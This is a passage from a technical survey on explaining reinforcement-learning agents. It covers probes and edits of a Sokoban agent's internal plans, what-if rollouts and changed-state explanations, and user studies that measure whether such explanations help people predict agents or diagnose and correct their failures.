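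Designers can build an agent so that its predictions affect its behaviour. In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a small network that checks, while the robot moves, whether the latest camera image still fits the predicted video and the remaining actions. If the network's confidence drops below 0.5, the robot stops and plans again. In randomised RoboTwin scenes, the robot succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 87.4% when the same model always carried out 64 actions before replanning. The predicted video can therefore affect when the robot abandons a plan, rather than which plan it picks. The network also sees the instruction and the real image, so one would have to edit the predicted video to learn how much the confidence score depends on it.

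### Plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban

The clearest demonstration so far that an internal prediction drives a reinforcement-learning agent's choices comes from an agent without a world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* studies a network that learned from reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can leave a box permanently stuck against a wall, so it helps to plan ahead. Each of the network's three layers updates its memory three times before every move.

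The researchers guessed that if the agent planned, it might represent two things about each square of the grid: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. For either one, the answer can be up, down, left, right or never. They trained linear probes to read these answers from the 32 numbers that a layer's memory holds for the square:

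$$l_k = w_k^\top g_{x,y}$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the memory at square $(x,y)$, $w_k$ is a vector that the probe learns for answer $k$, and a higher $l_k$ makes that answer more likely. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Their answers formed connected paths from boxes to targets when laid over the grid. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave its network 15 more updates, the decoded paths became better predictions of what it later did.

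At this point the evidence was still only predictive. A probe can find a pattern that accompanies an agent's choices without influencing them. To test the pattern's role, the researchers wrote to the memory as well as reading from it:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. Without changing the board, they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. If the decoded paths were the agent's plan, the agent should now take the long route and still solve the puzzle. For comparison, they repeated the edit with random vectors of similar size.

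| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way: probe vectors | Random vectors | Agent pushes a box the long way: probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Unlike the video experiments, this one had an edit with a specific meaning, a prediction made beforehand of which route the agent would take, and random vectors as a control. The edit marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to fill in the rest, and the paths decoded afterwards followed the new route. An engineer could therefore display the decoded paths as a rollout that drives the agent's decisions, even though the agent is model-free.

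These results still call for caution. The "never" edit was repeated at every step, so it kept pushing the agent off the short route rather than changing the plan once. The agent also never steps onto a wall, so the vector for "never" may partly encode walls. In that case, the edit might make the agent plan around an obstacle that isn't there. That would still be planning, but the vector would have a different meaning. The probes can find only the concepts the researchers thought to look for. Sokoban also suits the probes unusually well because each square of the board has its own place in the network's memory. The paper reports similar signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but it does not establish whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

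### What copying people does to the evidence

The Sokoban agent learned from reward, whereas the robot policies in these experiments learned largely by imitating recorded demonstrations. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, explains why this matters. Let $h$ be everything the robot has observed so far, and suppose it first generates a future $v$ and then an action to match. If it has learned both steps perfectly from the demonstrations, its chance of taking action $a$ is

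$$\int p(v \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, v)\, dv = p(a \mid h)$$

The right-hand side is how often the demonstrators took that action in that situation. Suppose human drivers took the long aisle on 90% of the mornings when the lamp was lit. A robot that imitates them through video will generate a film of the long aisle 90% of the time and then drive down that aisle. A robot that copies their turns directly will take the long aisle equally often. With perfect learning, the film makes no difference to behaviour, though with limited data it may help the robot learn, as Zhou and colleagues found. An observer can't tell which robot uses a film by watching them drive, so the test has to edit the film.

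The video robot could pass that test. If an engineer swaps in a film of the short aisle, the robot may well take the short aisle. It would then be faithful to report that the robot turned because it had generated a film of the long aisle, but not that it turned because the short aisle would have been slower, since it never predicted what would happen there. Yu distinguishes predicting a future from comparing the futures of alternative actions. A what-if explanation shows two futures, so an engineer who wants to present it as the agent's reason has to edit the predicted futures of both the fact and the foil.

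Reward can favour an agent that compares predicted futures, because these comparisons can lead to better outcomes than the demonstrators achieved. Evidence that imitating robots make little use of the picture is therefore a poor guide to a planner that scores the predicted results of each action. But training on reward does not guarantee that an agent compares futures, since the lamp-follower also learned from reward and needed only a lamp.

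## Testing whether people predict the agent better

A predicted future may confuse the supervisor even if the robot used it to decide to turn, and a film made only to explain may teach the supervisor a lot. To find out whether a film helps people predict the agent, researchers have to show it to them, ask what the agent will do, and check their answers. Many researchers only ask whether an explanation was clear or satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings measure people's opinions, and that a test should also measure what an explanation enables people to do.

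### What to ask

Gyevnar and Towers compare several things people could predict about an agent, including its next actions, goals and changed states. In experiments with rollouts, people have also predicted how a rollout would continue and whether the agent would succeed in new conditions.

| What people predict | Example from the warehouse | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which aisle will the robot take now? | It may be easy to guess, and one action reveals little about a long task |
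| Continuation | Which of these three films shows what the robot does next? | The score depends on how different the wrong films look |
| Goal or preference | Does the robot care more about speed or about avoiding carts? | Researchers need agents whose goals they know |
| Success in new conditions | Will the robot deliver on time if the lamp is broken? | Someone who always gives the same answer can score well |
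| Changed state | What would have to be different for the robot to take the short aisle? | Some explanations contain the answer |

A what-if explanation also shows what the agent actually did, which reveals its action in that situation. The test therefore has to use situations that the explanations didn't cover. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), participants studied a summary of an agent's policy and then predicted its actions in states that the summary had left out.

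The test needs new situations in which theories about the agent lead to different predictions, so it should include mornings with a burnt-out bulb and mornings with the lamp lit over an empty aisle.

People can also use everyday knowledge to predict what an agent will do. Anyone might guess that a taxi avoids mud without having learned anything about this taxi. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) taught people how a taxi robot and a robot that can ride a skateboard behave, then tested them in environments they had not seen. The researchers disguised how both worlds looked, which makes everyday knowledge less useful.

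### The comparison group and the score for guessing

People learn a lot about an agent just by watching it, so an experiment needs a control group that sees its ordinary behaviour. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), the control group saw the agent's actions, their effects and the score in a strategy game. Other groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both, so the researchers could measure what each addition contributed. For what-if films, the control group should watch the film of the fact for as long as the other group watches both films, so that any difference in their predictions comes from the foil.

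Researchers also need to know how well someone could score without understanding the agent. With three equally common answers, random guessing is right a third of the time. If the answers are not equally common, always giving the most common one does better. For example, if the robot takes the long aisle in 80% of the test cases, someone who always answers "long" scores 80%.

It also helps to ask how confident people are in each answer, because a supervisor who is wrong will probably check the robot if unsure but may not if certain.

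### How many people it takes

Suppose that half of the control group predicts the robot's aisle correctly, and that the films raise this to 65%. Each person answers one yes-or-no question. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1 = 0.5$, $p_2 = 0.65$, and $\bar p = 0.575$ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The result is

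$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.699 + 0.84 \times 0.691)^2}{0.15^2} = \frac{3.81}{0.0225} \approx 170$$

so the experiment needs about 340 people in total.

Asking each person ten questions reduces the number of people needed, but not to 17 per group. Someone who has misunderstood the robot will get most of the ten wrong, so the later answers add less information than the first. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, ten of them provide about as much information as $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.2) = 3.6$ independent answers, and each group needs about 48 people. Most studies of rollouts have had far fewer people per group.

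### Rollouts from unusual situations

An agent's ordinary runs may never include the situation in which someone later has to predict its behaviour. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues tried to address this by using a second policy to steer the agent into an unusual situation before letting it act on its own. These rollouts show what the agent would do from there, not what would have happened if it had taken a different action.

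The experiment used a simulated grid of four connected rooms. In the first task, the agent usually reached its goal from the room it had trained in but usually failed from the room used in the test. Each participant watched ten films and then answered ten questions, each time picking the agent's continuation from three options. One wrong continuation came from a policy that always succeeded, and the other from a policy that failed in a visibly different way. In a second task, people judged whether the agent would succeed from a given state.

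| Films that people watched | Chose the right continuation (10 people per group) | Judged success correctly (17–21 people per group) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary runs | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Ordinary runs containing the agent's most decisive moments | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Runs from unusual states | 36.4% | 69.0% |

Random guessing on the first task would score 33.3%. A group of ten people gave 100 answers, and even if those answers were independent, luck would typically shift the score by about five points. The study therefore doesn't show that even the best group did better than guessing.

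The 4% is more surprising, because people who knew nothing about the agent would have scored much higher. These viewers had never seen the agent in the test room and had mostly seen it succeed, so they probably chose the continuation in which it succeeded again. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The unusual films seem to have removed this false belief without replacing it with a correct one. Their viewers scored 32 points higher than viewers of the random runs but only 3 points higher than they would have by guessing, so a study should report both comparisons.

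In the second task, people judged two agents, each of which could succeed from only one of the four rooms. The differences between groups were not significant. If the questions covered the rooms equally, always answering "it will fail" would have scored 75%, higher than any of the three groups.

Frost and colleagues had the agent walk to the unusual states instead of placing it there, which guaranteed that it could reach them. Reachability may matter for changed-state explanations too. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) searched for changed states that the agent could easily reach and that were likely to lead to the desired outcome. In their user study, explanations using these states helped people understand the agent better than existing methods did.

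### Two futures on the highway

Amitai and colleagues tested COViz on people with little knowledge of AI, using three driving agents that received different rewards for lane changes, speed and driving in the right-most lane. Participants watched four scenarios for each agent and then judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized.

In the first study, each person saw one kind of display. The control group saw clips of the same kind of moments without explanations. In the second study, everyone saw all three displays with explanations, each for a different agent. The scores are the average share of correct comparisons.

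| Display | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Clips without explanation | 0.31 | Not tested |
| What-if films | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| What-if films and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination clearly beat either display alone in both studies. What-if films did not differ significantly from reward bars. The paper's main text includes no significance test comparing what-if films with the plain clips, which would show whether the foil helps by itself. If each person gave one answer, a study would need about 300 people per group to reliably detect a rise from 0.31 to 0.42. Each person here made several comparisons, but the two groups had only 27 and 30 people.

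It is also hard to tell which of these scores beat guessing. The question the paper quotes has two options, "high-speed or lane change", so guessing should score 0.5. If so, every group except the one that saw the combined display scored below chance. Yet the paper says that what-if films and reward bars did better than random, without giving the score for random guessing.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, suggests an explanation. It used the same three reward settings, plus a fourth agent rewarded only for being in the right-most lane, and participants could also answer that an agent was indifferent between two rewards. If the later studies kept this third option, guessing would score 0.33, so the plain clips would be about as good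 as guessing and the what-if films slightly better. If they dropped it, both misled people, the what-if films a little less. The advantage of the combined display holds either way, because it comes from comparing groups.

Some of the rise from 0.45 to 0.64 could come from comparing two sets of reward bars rather than from watching the what-if films. People who saw only reward bars got them for the action the agent chose, while people who saw the combined display also got bars for the foil. A group with both sets of bars and no film would show how much the films add. Practice is another possible cause in the second study, where people always saw the combined display last, but not in the first.

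The scoring adds another difficulty. The correct answers came from the reward settings, which may not match what a car visibly does, so someone who describes a car's behaviour accurately could still lose points. Septon and colleagues had a similar problem with Pac-Man. Their agent with no special weighting concentrated on ordinary pills, which earn the least, because the maze contains so many of them. They had to watch full games and inspect the Q-values to decide what each agent preferred. In the highway study, Amitai and colleagues say one agent was especially tricky because changing lanes and being in the right-most lane tend to go together. The combined display helped most with that agent.

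The results also depended on the choice of moments. When the researchers sampled states at random from ordinary driving, all the explanations helped in informative states. In less informative ones, people did better than guessing only with the combined display.

### When a comparison is extra work

What-if films rely on the idea that comparison makes an agent easier to understand. Narayanan and colleagues tested this idea with decision trees, which are charts of yes-or-no questions, instead of films. Participants first memorised how a player called Alice moves through a maze. She goes up in one half, down in the other, and stays put if something is in the way. Participants then used a tree to predict a second player's next move. A complete tree gave a move at the end of every branch, while a contrastive tree showed "same as Alice" wherever the two players would make the same move.

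Each participant made eight predictions, covering every combination of small and large trees. A small tree had four or five end points and a large one had nine or ten. Participants were usually right, with accuracy ranging from 72% to 92% and no significant differences between the two kinds of tree, so the researchers mainly compared speed.

| | Contrastive tree is small | Contrastive tree is large |
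|---|---|---|
| **Complete tree is small** | Similar speed, but the complete tree felt easier | The complete tree was faster and felt easier |
| **Complete tree is large** | No significant difference | The complete tree was faster |

The contrastive tree never did significantly better than the complete one, even when it was about half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that people may have found it tiring to keep Alice's rule in mind. They also expect contrastive explanations to do relatively better when the complete description is too big to follow, as it would be for most neural networks.

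A what-if film shows the foil on the screen, so viewers don't have to remember it, though they do have to follow two cars at once. The maze result therefore doesn't count directly against such films, but it does mean that researchers should compare them with a good account of the agent's behaviour, not only with no explanation. The researchers also excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions. A warehouse that gave all its staff the same display would be showing it to people like those excluded.

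### Two paths and a sentence

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested their experiential explanations, which add a sentence about sources of reward to the two paths, on 81 people. Participants had to predict whether an agent crossing a room to a green square would go up or down. Some coloured shapes in the room were dangerous, but participants didn't know which.

The program decided which shape was dangerous only after the participant had answered, so everyone's first prediction was wrong and gave them a mistake to learn from. Participants then saw the correct answer, with or without an explanation, and predicted the agent's direction in two more rooms where the same shape was dangerous.

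| What people saw after each answer | Both later predictions right |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 55.0% |
| Map of the agent's highest value at each position | 63.2% |
| Both paths, with an average Q-value for each | 66.7% |
| Both paths, with a sentence about the danger | 85.7% |

Guessing would get both right 25% of the time. People who saw only the correct answer did much better, so an experiment without a control group could greatly overstate how much an explanation helps. People who saw the experiential explanations did significantly better than those who saw only the correct answer. Their lead over the groups that saw the map or the Q-values was not significant, with about 20 people in each group.

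The last two rows both involve two paths, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the text. People who read the sentence were told that going down would pass through regions "influenced by the dangerous blue obstacles", so they knew which colour the agent avoids and could apply that in the next room. People who saw Q-values of 9.85 and 9.69 had to work out the reason for the difference. When participants described their reasoning, 71% of those who read the sentences used the kinds of information in them, compared with 28% of those who saw Q-values.

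This suggests that a what-if film should come with a few words about the difference that matters. But the task was unusually well suited to a short verbal explanation, because one fact about a colour was enough to answer every question. The researchers also built explanations for Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft with many sources of reward, but their results for that game measure how closely the predictors match the agent's values, not what people learned.

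### Liking an explanation and learning from it

After the second highway study, Amitai and colleagues asked participants to rank the three displays. Of the 49 people, 28 put the what-if films first, and 26 put the combined display last, although it had produced by far the most correct answers. One participant called the combination "too confusing for me".

Ratings in the first study were also a poor guide to how accurately people answered. The plain clips received the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, but led to the fewest correct answers. Average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 for every explained display, even though people who saw only what-if films or only reward bars were wrong more often than right. None of the differences in satisfaction or confidence between displays was significant. Septon and colleagues similarly found that reward bars improved people's judgements compared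 with video summaries but did not make them more satisfied.

The explanations people like best can also be the ones that most help them predict the agent. In the study of experiential explanations, people rated the most effective explanation highest on everything except trust. Of those who described their explanation as useful, 89% got both predictions right. But nobody can know in advance whether ratings will track performance, so researchers have to measure performance.

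Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) directly compared four kinds of explanation in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people then tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation, answering four questions for each kind.

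| Explanation | Right goal (guessing 25%) |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Both forward-looking explanations did better than the two about the next action. However, the 34.9% came mostly from one goal. The agent whose goal was to lose a life was the only one that had negative expected rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign, and they did half the time. Their accuracy on the other three goals was close to guessing.

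Averages over goals can also hide a bias in people's guesses. Participants shown the sentence describing the next action chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, presumably because a sensible player would try to survive. Someone who guessed "survive" at that rate would identify the surviving agent 36% of the time without any understanding. Participants identified it 46.5% of the time, so the sentence helped less than a comparison with 25% would suggest.

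People's accuracy did not correlate with how easy they found an explanation or how well they thought they understood it. Higher confidence in individual answers went with higher accuracy only for the video. With the sentence about the next action, more confident people were more often wrong.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a similar result for groups of agents. A new kind of summary helped people answer questions about how the agents coordinate, but participants showed only a limited preference for it. The researchers suspect that people liked the older display because it resembled a familiar flowchart.

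### When a learned model makes the film

The video in the Ms. Pac-Man study showed recorded play, not an imagined future. In the other experiments with rollouts, a simulator generated the events using the real rules of the environment.

| Study | What people saw of the agent's behaviour | Where the events came from |
|---|---|---|
| Frost and colleagues | Rollouts from unusual states | True simulator |
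| Amitai and colleagues | Fact and foil together | True simulator |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Two paths and a sentence | True simulator for the paths, learned predictors for the sentence |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Decision trees, no rollouts | Trees that matched the policy in at least 99% of sampled states |
| Towers and colleagues | Video, or a forecast of rewards | Recorded play for the video, the agent's learned predictions for the forecast |

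None of these studies showed people future events predicted by a world model, so viewers of the what-if films could safely believe that every event they saw could really happen. The researchers therefore did not have to test what happens when people believe a false film.

Robots that predict video make this gap more pressing, because a preview is now easy to produce. Sidorov and colleagues compared their robot policy's predicted frames with the frames that followed, using a repeat of the last observed frame as one baseline. This compares only images, so a close match doesn't establish that a person could use the preview to predict whether the robot will drop the block. A study with people should adapt the baseline by showing the control group the current camera image without the preview. The next second usually looks much like the present one, so viewers might predict the robot well from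 that image alone.

In the four-room study, people who watched films of ordinary runs scored far below chance, even though the films were accurate, because the runs were unrepresentative. A world model could mislead people further by inventing successes, as the robot model that Xu and colleagues tested often did.

Suppose that a correct film raises people's accuracy from 50% to 65%, as in the sample-size example, and that a false one lowers it to 30%. If a share $w$ of the films is false, average accuracy is

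$$0.65(1-w) + 0.30w$$

which falls to 50% when $w = 0.43$. A model with 20% false films would then still look helpful, with average accuracy at 58%. But if the false films were mostly about rare actions, people would do worse than with no films at all in exactly the cases where they had the least other experience to rely on.

A study could measure this by giving three groups the same moments from the same agent. One group would see ordinary behaviour, the second what-if videos from the true simulator, and the third what-if videos from a learned world model. The test would include moments where the researchers know the model is wrong, and they would report prediction accuracy on those separately. A fourth group could see the learned model's videos with a warning about how often such videos had been wrong for similar actions. If this group still trusted the false videos, a warning would not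 be enough, and the engineer would have to withhold them.

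## Helping people find and correct the cause of a failure

A person can predict an agent's behavior from a pattern that keeps holding, but to correct a failure, they need to find its cause and a change that fixes the problem without creating a new one. Suppose the bulb over the short aisle burns out, and the lamp-following robot gets stuck behind a cart there on three busy mornings in a row. By then a worker at the dock can correctly predict which way the robot will turn without having noticed the dead bulb.

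### What a person can change

| What to change | Example from the warehouse | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | Replace the bulb | The robot's turn depends on the lamp |
| The command | Order the robot into the long aisle, or steer it by hand | Which aisle is better this morning |
| The reward | Add a penalty for getting stuck | The old reward made getting stuck worthwhile |
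| The training data | Add trips with a dead bulb and carts in the aisle | Which situations the training left out |
| The policy | Install another version of the robot's software | How that version would behave here |

People who work beside the robot can usually make only the first two changes. Developers can make the others, but may pick the wrong one. A penalty for getting stuck wouldn't help, because delays already reduce the robot's reward and its training never included a dead bulb. Extra training trips would help only if the camera can detect some other sign of carts, such as people at the dock.

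People can get better at naming the cause of a failure without getting equally better at choosing a remedy. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed 70 people a simulated kitchen robot that failed for one of six reasons, each with a single remedy. Some people got no explanation, some read only which action had failed, such as "Robot could not find the object," and others also read why, such as that the object was hidden from view. Reading the reason made people significantly better at naming the cause, but the paper reports that it made them significantly better at choosing a remedy only when compared with no explanation. In a second experiment with 41 people, explanations generated by a trained network significantly helped people name causes, but the improvement in choosing remedies fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Each group had only 12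 to 15 people, so these experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### When a forward rollout tells the user little

Singh and colleagues argue that showing where the user's preferred action would have led doesn't explain why the agent did something else. Someone who names the action they wanted usually has its result in mind already. For example, if a supervisor wanted a robot to take the long aisle, a video of a smooth delivery through that aisle would show what the supervisor already expected, but not why the robot turned the other way.

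The strength of this argument depends on who is mistaken. When the supervisor first asked why the robot had avoided the short aisle, the robot had chosen well and the supervisor didn't know about the carts, so they learned something new from a forward rollout. If the supervisor already knows that the robot has chosen badly, they need to learn about the robot rather than its surroundings.

A forward rollout can also help a developer if it shows where the agent's predictions are wrong. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), experts inspected the predictions of an agent that plans with a learned model of a strategy game. They found a base whose predicted health rose from one state to the next. They also found two actions that should have left one part of the battlefield identical, but for which the model predicted different numbers of soldiers there.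 Errors like these point to the component that needs retraining, though the experts had to find them largely by intuition.

### A world model that runs backwards

Singh and colleagues instead use a changed-state explanation, a picture of how the world would have had to look for the agent to choose the action the user wanted. Beside Dreamer's ordinary world model, they train a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state:

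$$p(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

The reverse model learns from the same recorded experience, after some preparation.

1. The program copies each stretch of experience and removes the signals for reward and for whether the episode continues.
2. It reverses the order of the images, so the robot appears to back out of the aisle towards the dock.
3. It shifts the actions by one place. Without this shift, the image of the aisle would come with the action the robot took there, instead of the turn that brought it there.
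4. It trains the reverse model with Dreamer's usual losses, except that the prediction loss covers only the images.

The user then names a preferred action $a'$, and the forward model predicts the state $s'_{t+1}$ that would follow. From that state and action, the reverse model generates an earlier state $s'_t$. The decoder turns $s'_t$ into a picture, which the user compares with what was really there.

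Nothing in these steps asks the policy what it would do in the generated state. The policy affects the picture only through the training data. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained reverse model satisfies

$$p(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \;\propto\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\;d(s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that collected the data and $d(s_t)$ is how often the data contain the state. The model therefore favours common states in which the agent tended to choose the action and from which the action leads to the right place.

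Suppose that on an ordinary morning, with the lamp working, the supervisor asks what would have made the robot take the short aisle. If 990 of its 1,000 recorded turns into that aisle happened while the lamp was dark, and the inside of the aisle looks the same either way, the reverse model will draw a dark lamp about 99% of the time. The picture then includes the real cause of the turn, which the films of carts never did. But nearly all of those trips were at night, so the picture will also show a dock without people, and the supervisor can't tell whether the robot responds to the lamp or to the people. An engineer could find out by changing one of them at a time and running the policy on each result.

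### The coffee study

Singh and colleagues tested their pictures on 70 people. They trained agents to make coffee in a small grid world, using invented recipes with ingredients such as lava so that common sense would be little help. Then they tampered with the world and recorded how the agents failed. Everyone saw a video of each failure and four snapshots from it. For 37 people, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent had expected. The other 33 saw no generated pictures. Participants named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

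| What the researchers had done | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked the way to an object it needed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an object it needed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The differences were significant in every scenario, and the pictures didn't slow people down. People who saw them also reported more trust and less mental effort. The scenario most like the lamp is the one where the agent depended on a missing object that was irrelevant to the recipe. Almost three quarters of the people with pictures still failed to identify that cause.

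The agents were unusually easy to explain this way. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted them, training each in a world whose layout never changed, so that they would fail when something moved. The reverse model learned from the same experience, so its picture of what the agent expected would tend to show the original layout. Participants could then find the cause by comparing that layout with the changed one. A screenshot of the world before the change might have worked just as well, and a control group given one would have shown whether the reverse model added anything. An agent trained in thousands of kitchens would have no single original layout to use for comparison.

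The control group also saw no forward rollout, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that users learn little from forward rollouts. Participants did not try to correct the agents either. Singh and colleagues suggest that users could correct them by altering the environment, but acknowledge that they did not directly study this.

*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to use a changed state to correct a policy. Suppose a household robot that trained on ceramic mugs crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner demonstrates the right behaviour once. A program then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would make the robot act as the owner did, such as turning the glass mug into a ceramic one. It asks the owner whether the material should matter. If the owner says no, the program makes copies of the demonstration with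 mugs of other materials and trains the robot on them. In simulated tasks with real users, this procedure helped people identify irrelevant features and reduced the number of demonstrations the robots needed.

The owner's answer affects what the robot learns, however. Suppose a worker steers the warehouse robot down the long aisle on the morning when the bulb is dead, then tells the program that the lamp is irrelevant. The program will train the robot to take the long aisle whether the lamp is lit or dark. The robot will no longer get stuck, but it may take this slower aisle every night.

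### Changed actions and unwarranted confidence

A forward approach to failures is to look for what the agent should have done differently. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, present a program that starts from a failure, such as a car crash, and goes back $k$ actions. It then searches for a changed sequence of actions that avoids the failure. Every candidate must work under the same random events as the original episode, including the same behaviour by the other cars. Among those that do, the program prefers sequences that

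- stay close to the original actions,
- change few of them,
- change recent ones rather than early ones, and
- would also avoid the failure under other random events.

These aims conflict, so the program uses an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with slightly altered copies of the original sequence, then repeatedly recombines and mutates them. It keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on every aim, so a user can get several alternatives, such as slowing down or changing lanes.

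The printed formula for recency gives every changed action the same weight, $2/(k(k+1))$, so the result depends only on how many actions changed. Multiplying each weight by the number of steps back from the failure would penalize earlier changes more and keep the total between 0 and 1.

On a simulated highway, with $k = 5$, ACTER found an alternative for 89% of 247 crashes. These alternatives avoided the crash with an average probability of 0.85 when the random events changed, compared with 0.61–0.76 for simpler methods. In a second task, growing a tomato plant, ACTER found an alternative for all 62 failures. However, the paper lists the probability of avoiding failure under changed random events as 0 for every method in this task, so the alternatives may have worked only in the original weather.

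Gajcin and Dusparic then divided 60 people into two groups and showed each person ten highway crashes. Both groups saw which earlier action to change, but only one group saw what the car should have done instead. Everyone then saw new crashes without explanations and had to identify which action to change and how to prevent the crash. The researchers dropped one of the ten test questions because of a display error.

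| | Saw the changed action | Saw only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the right action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Found a way to prevent the crash | 17.03% | 18.5% |

Each group had 30 people answering nine questions each, so the gap in the first row is one answer out of 270. Even if all the answers were independent, the study couldn't rule out a benefit of nearly 9 percentage points for identifying the action, but it does rule out one as large as the 38 points in the coffee study. The study had no group that saw no explanations, so it can't show whether either kind taught people anything. Both groups found the right action more than twice as often as the right remedy.

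People who saw the changed actions were no better at either task, but they reported more confidence in their understanding of the agent (p = 0.0342) and rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable. Such unwarranted confidence could lead a supervisor to apply a fix to a whole fleet of robots without first trying it on one. The evidence for the effect is weak, though, because the researchers tested eight ratings and none of the differences would be significant after the usual correction for eight tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that earlier work on classifiers also found false confidence after counterfactual explanations, which makes the result more plausible.

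### Changed states that the agent can reach

To find changed states that the agent can reach, Gajcin and Dusparic's RACCER searches for a sequence of actions $A$ that leads from the present state to one in which the agent would choose the desired action. It gives each sequence a penalty:

$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$$

$R$ is the length of the sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $F$ is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions, so a sequence the agent would never follow is penalized. $S$ is how often the agent does not choose the desired action in the final state, measured over several simulations of the sequence. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of each term. A tree search explores possible sequences, discards any whose final state does not produce the desired action, and returns the one with the lowest penalty.

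Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023). GANterfactual-RL groups recorded states by the action the agent chose in them, then trains an image generator to make a state from one group look like it belongs to another while changing as little as possible. Similar generators turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. The method doesn't need to run the environment, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent would choose the new action. In Huber and colleagues' tests on Atari games, the agent did so in 46–70% of cases.

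In a small grid game where the agent has to shoot a dragon, the changed states that RACCER found always obeyed the game's rules and always led the agent to take the desired action. GANterfactual-RL's changed states obeyed the rules 76% of the time and led to the desired action 58% of the time. When the agent was poorly trained, and so most in need of correction, only 47% of GANterfactual-RL's changed states obeyed the rules. However, RACCER found a changed state for only about three quarters of the requests, mostly because a well-trained agent would never take some of the requested actions.

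In the user study, the 63 people who saw states from RACCER correctly predicted the agent's actions in new situations 76.19% of the time, compared with 70.94% for the 58 who saw states from GANterfactual-RL (p = 0.0185). Gajcin and Dusparic describe removing unrealistic states from the study, but not states in which the agent would not have taken the desired action. If those remained, the GANterfactual-RL group saw many false examples, and the five-point gap may have arisen because true examples teach people more than false ones. The result therefore doesn't establish that reachable states teach people more.

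Participants also chose which of two agents would better suit a goal, such as keeping costs low. This task resembles a real correction in which one policy replaces another. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 58.62%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the groups was not significant.

Huber and colleagues had found a similar split in their study of three Pac-Man agents, which did include a control group. When asked to identify what mattered most to each agent, people given GANterfactual-RL's changed states scored 1.65 out of 3, while those given none scored 0.80. Yet the first group was no better at choosing an agent to survive longer or score more points. The researchers may also have exaggerated the gain in understanding by excluding people who never looked at the changed states, since that rule couldn't apply to the control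 group. They kept all 30 people in the control group but only 23 of the 30 given GANterfactual-RL's states.

Huber and colleagues suggest that people who understand an agent's strategy may still not know whether it works. In Pac-Man, people tend to assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive one can earn more by eating ghosts. Forward rollouts might help people choose between these agents, because they show the results of each strategy.

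### Making the cause stand out

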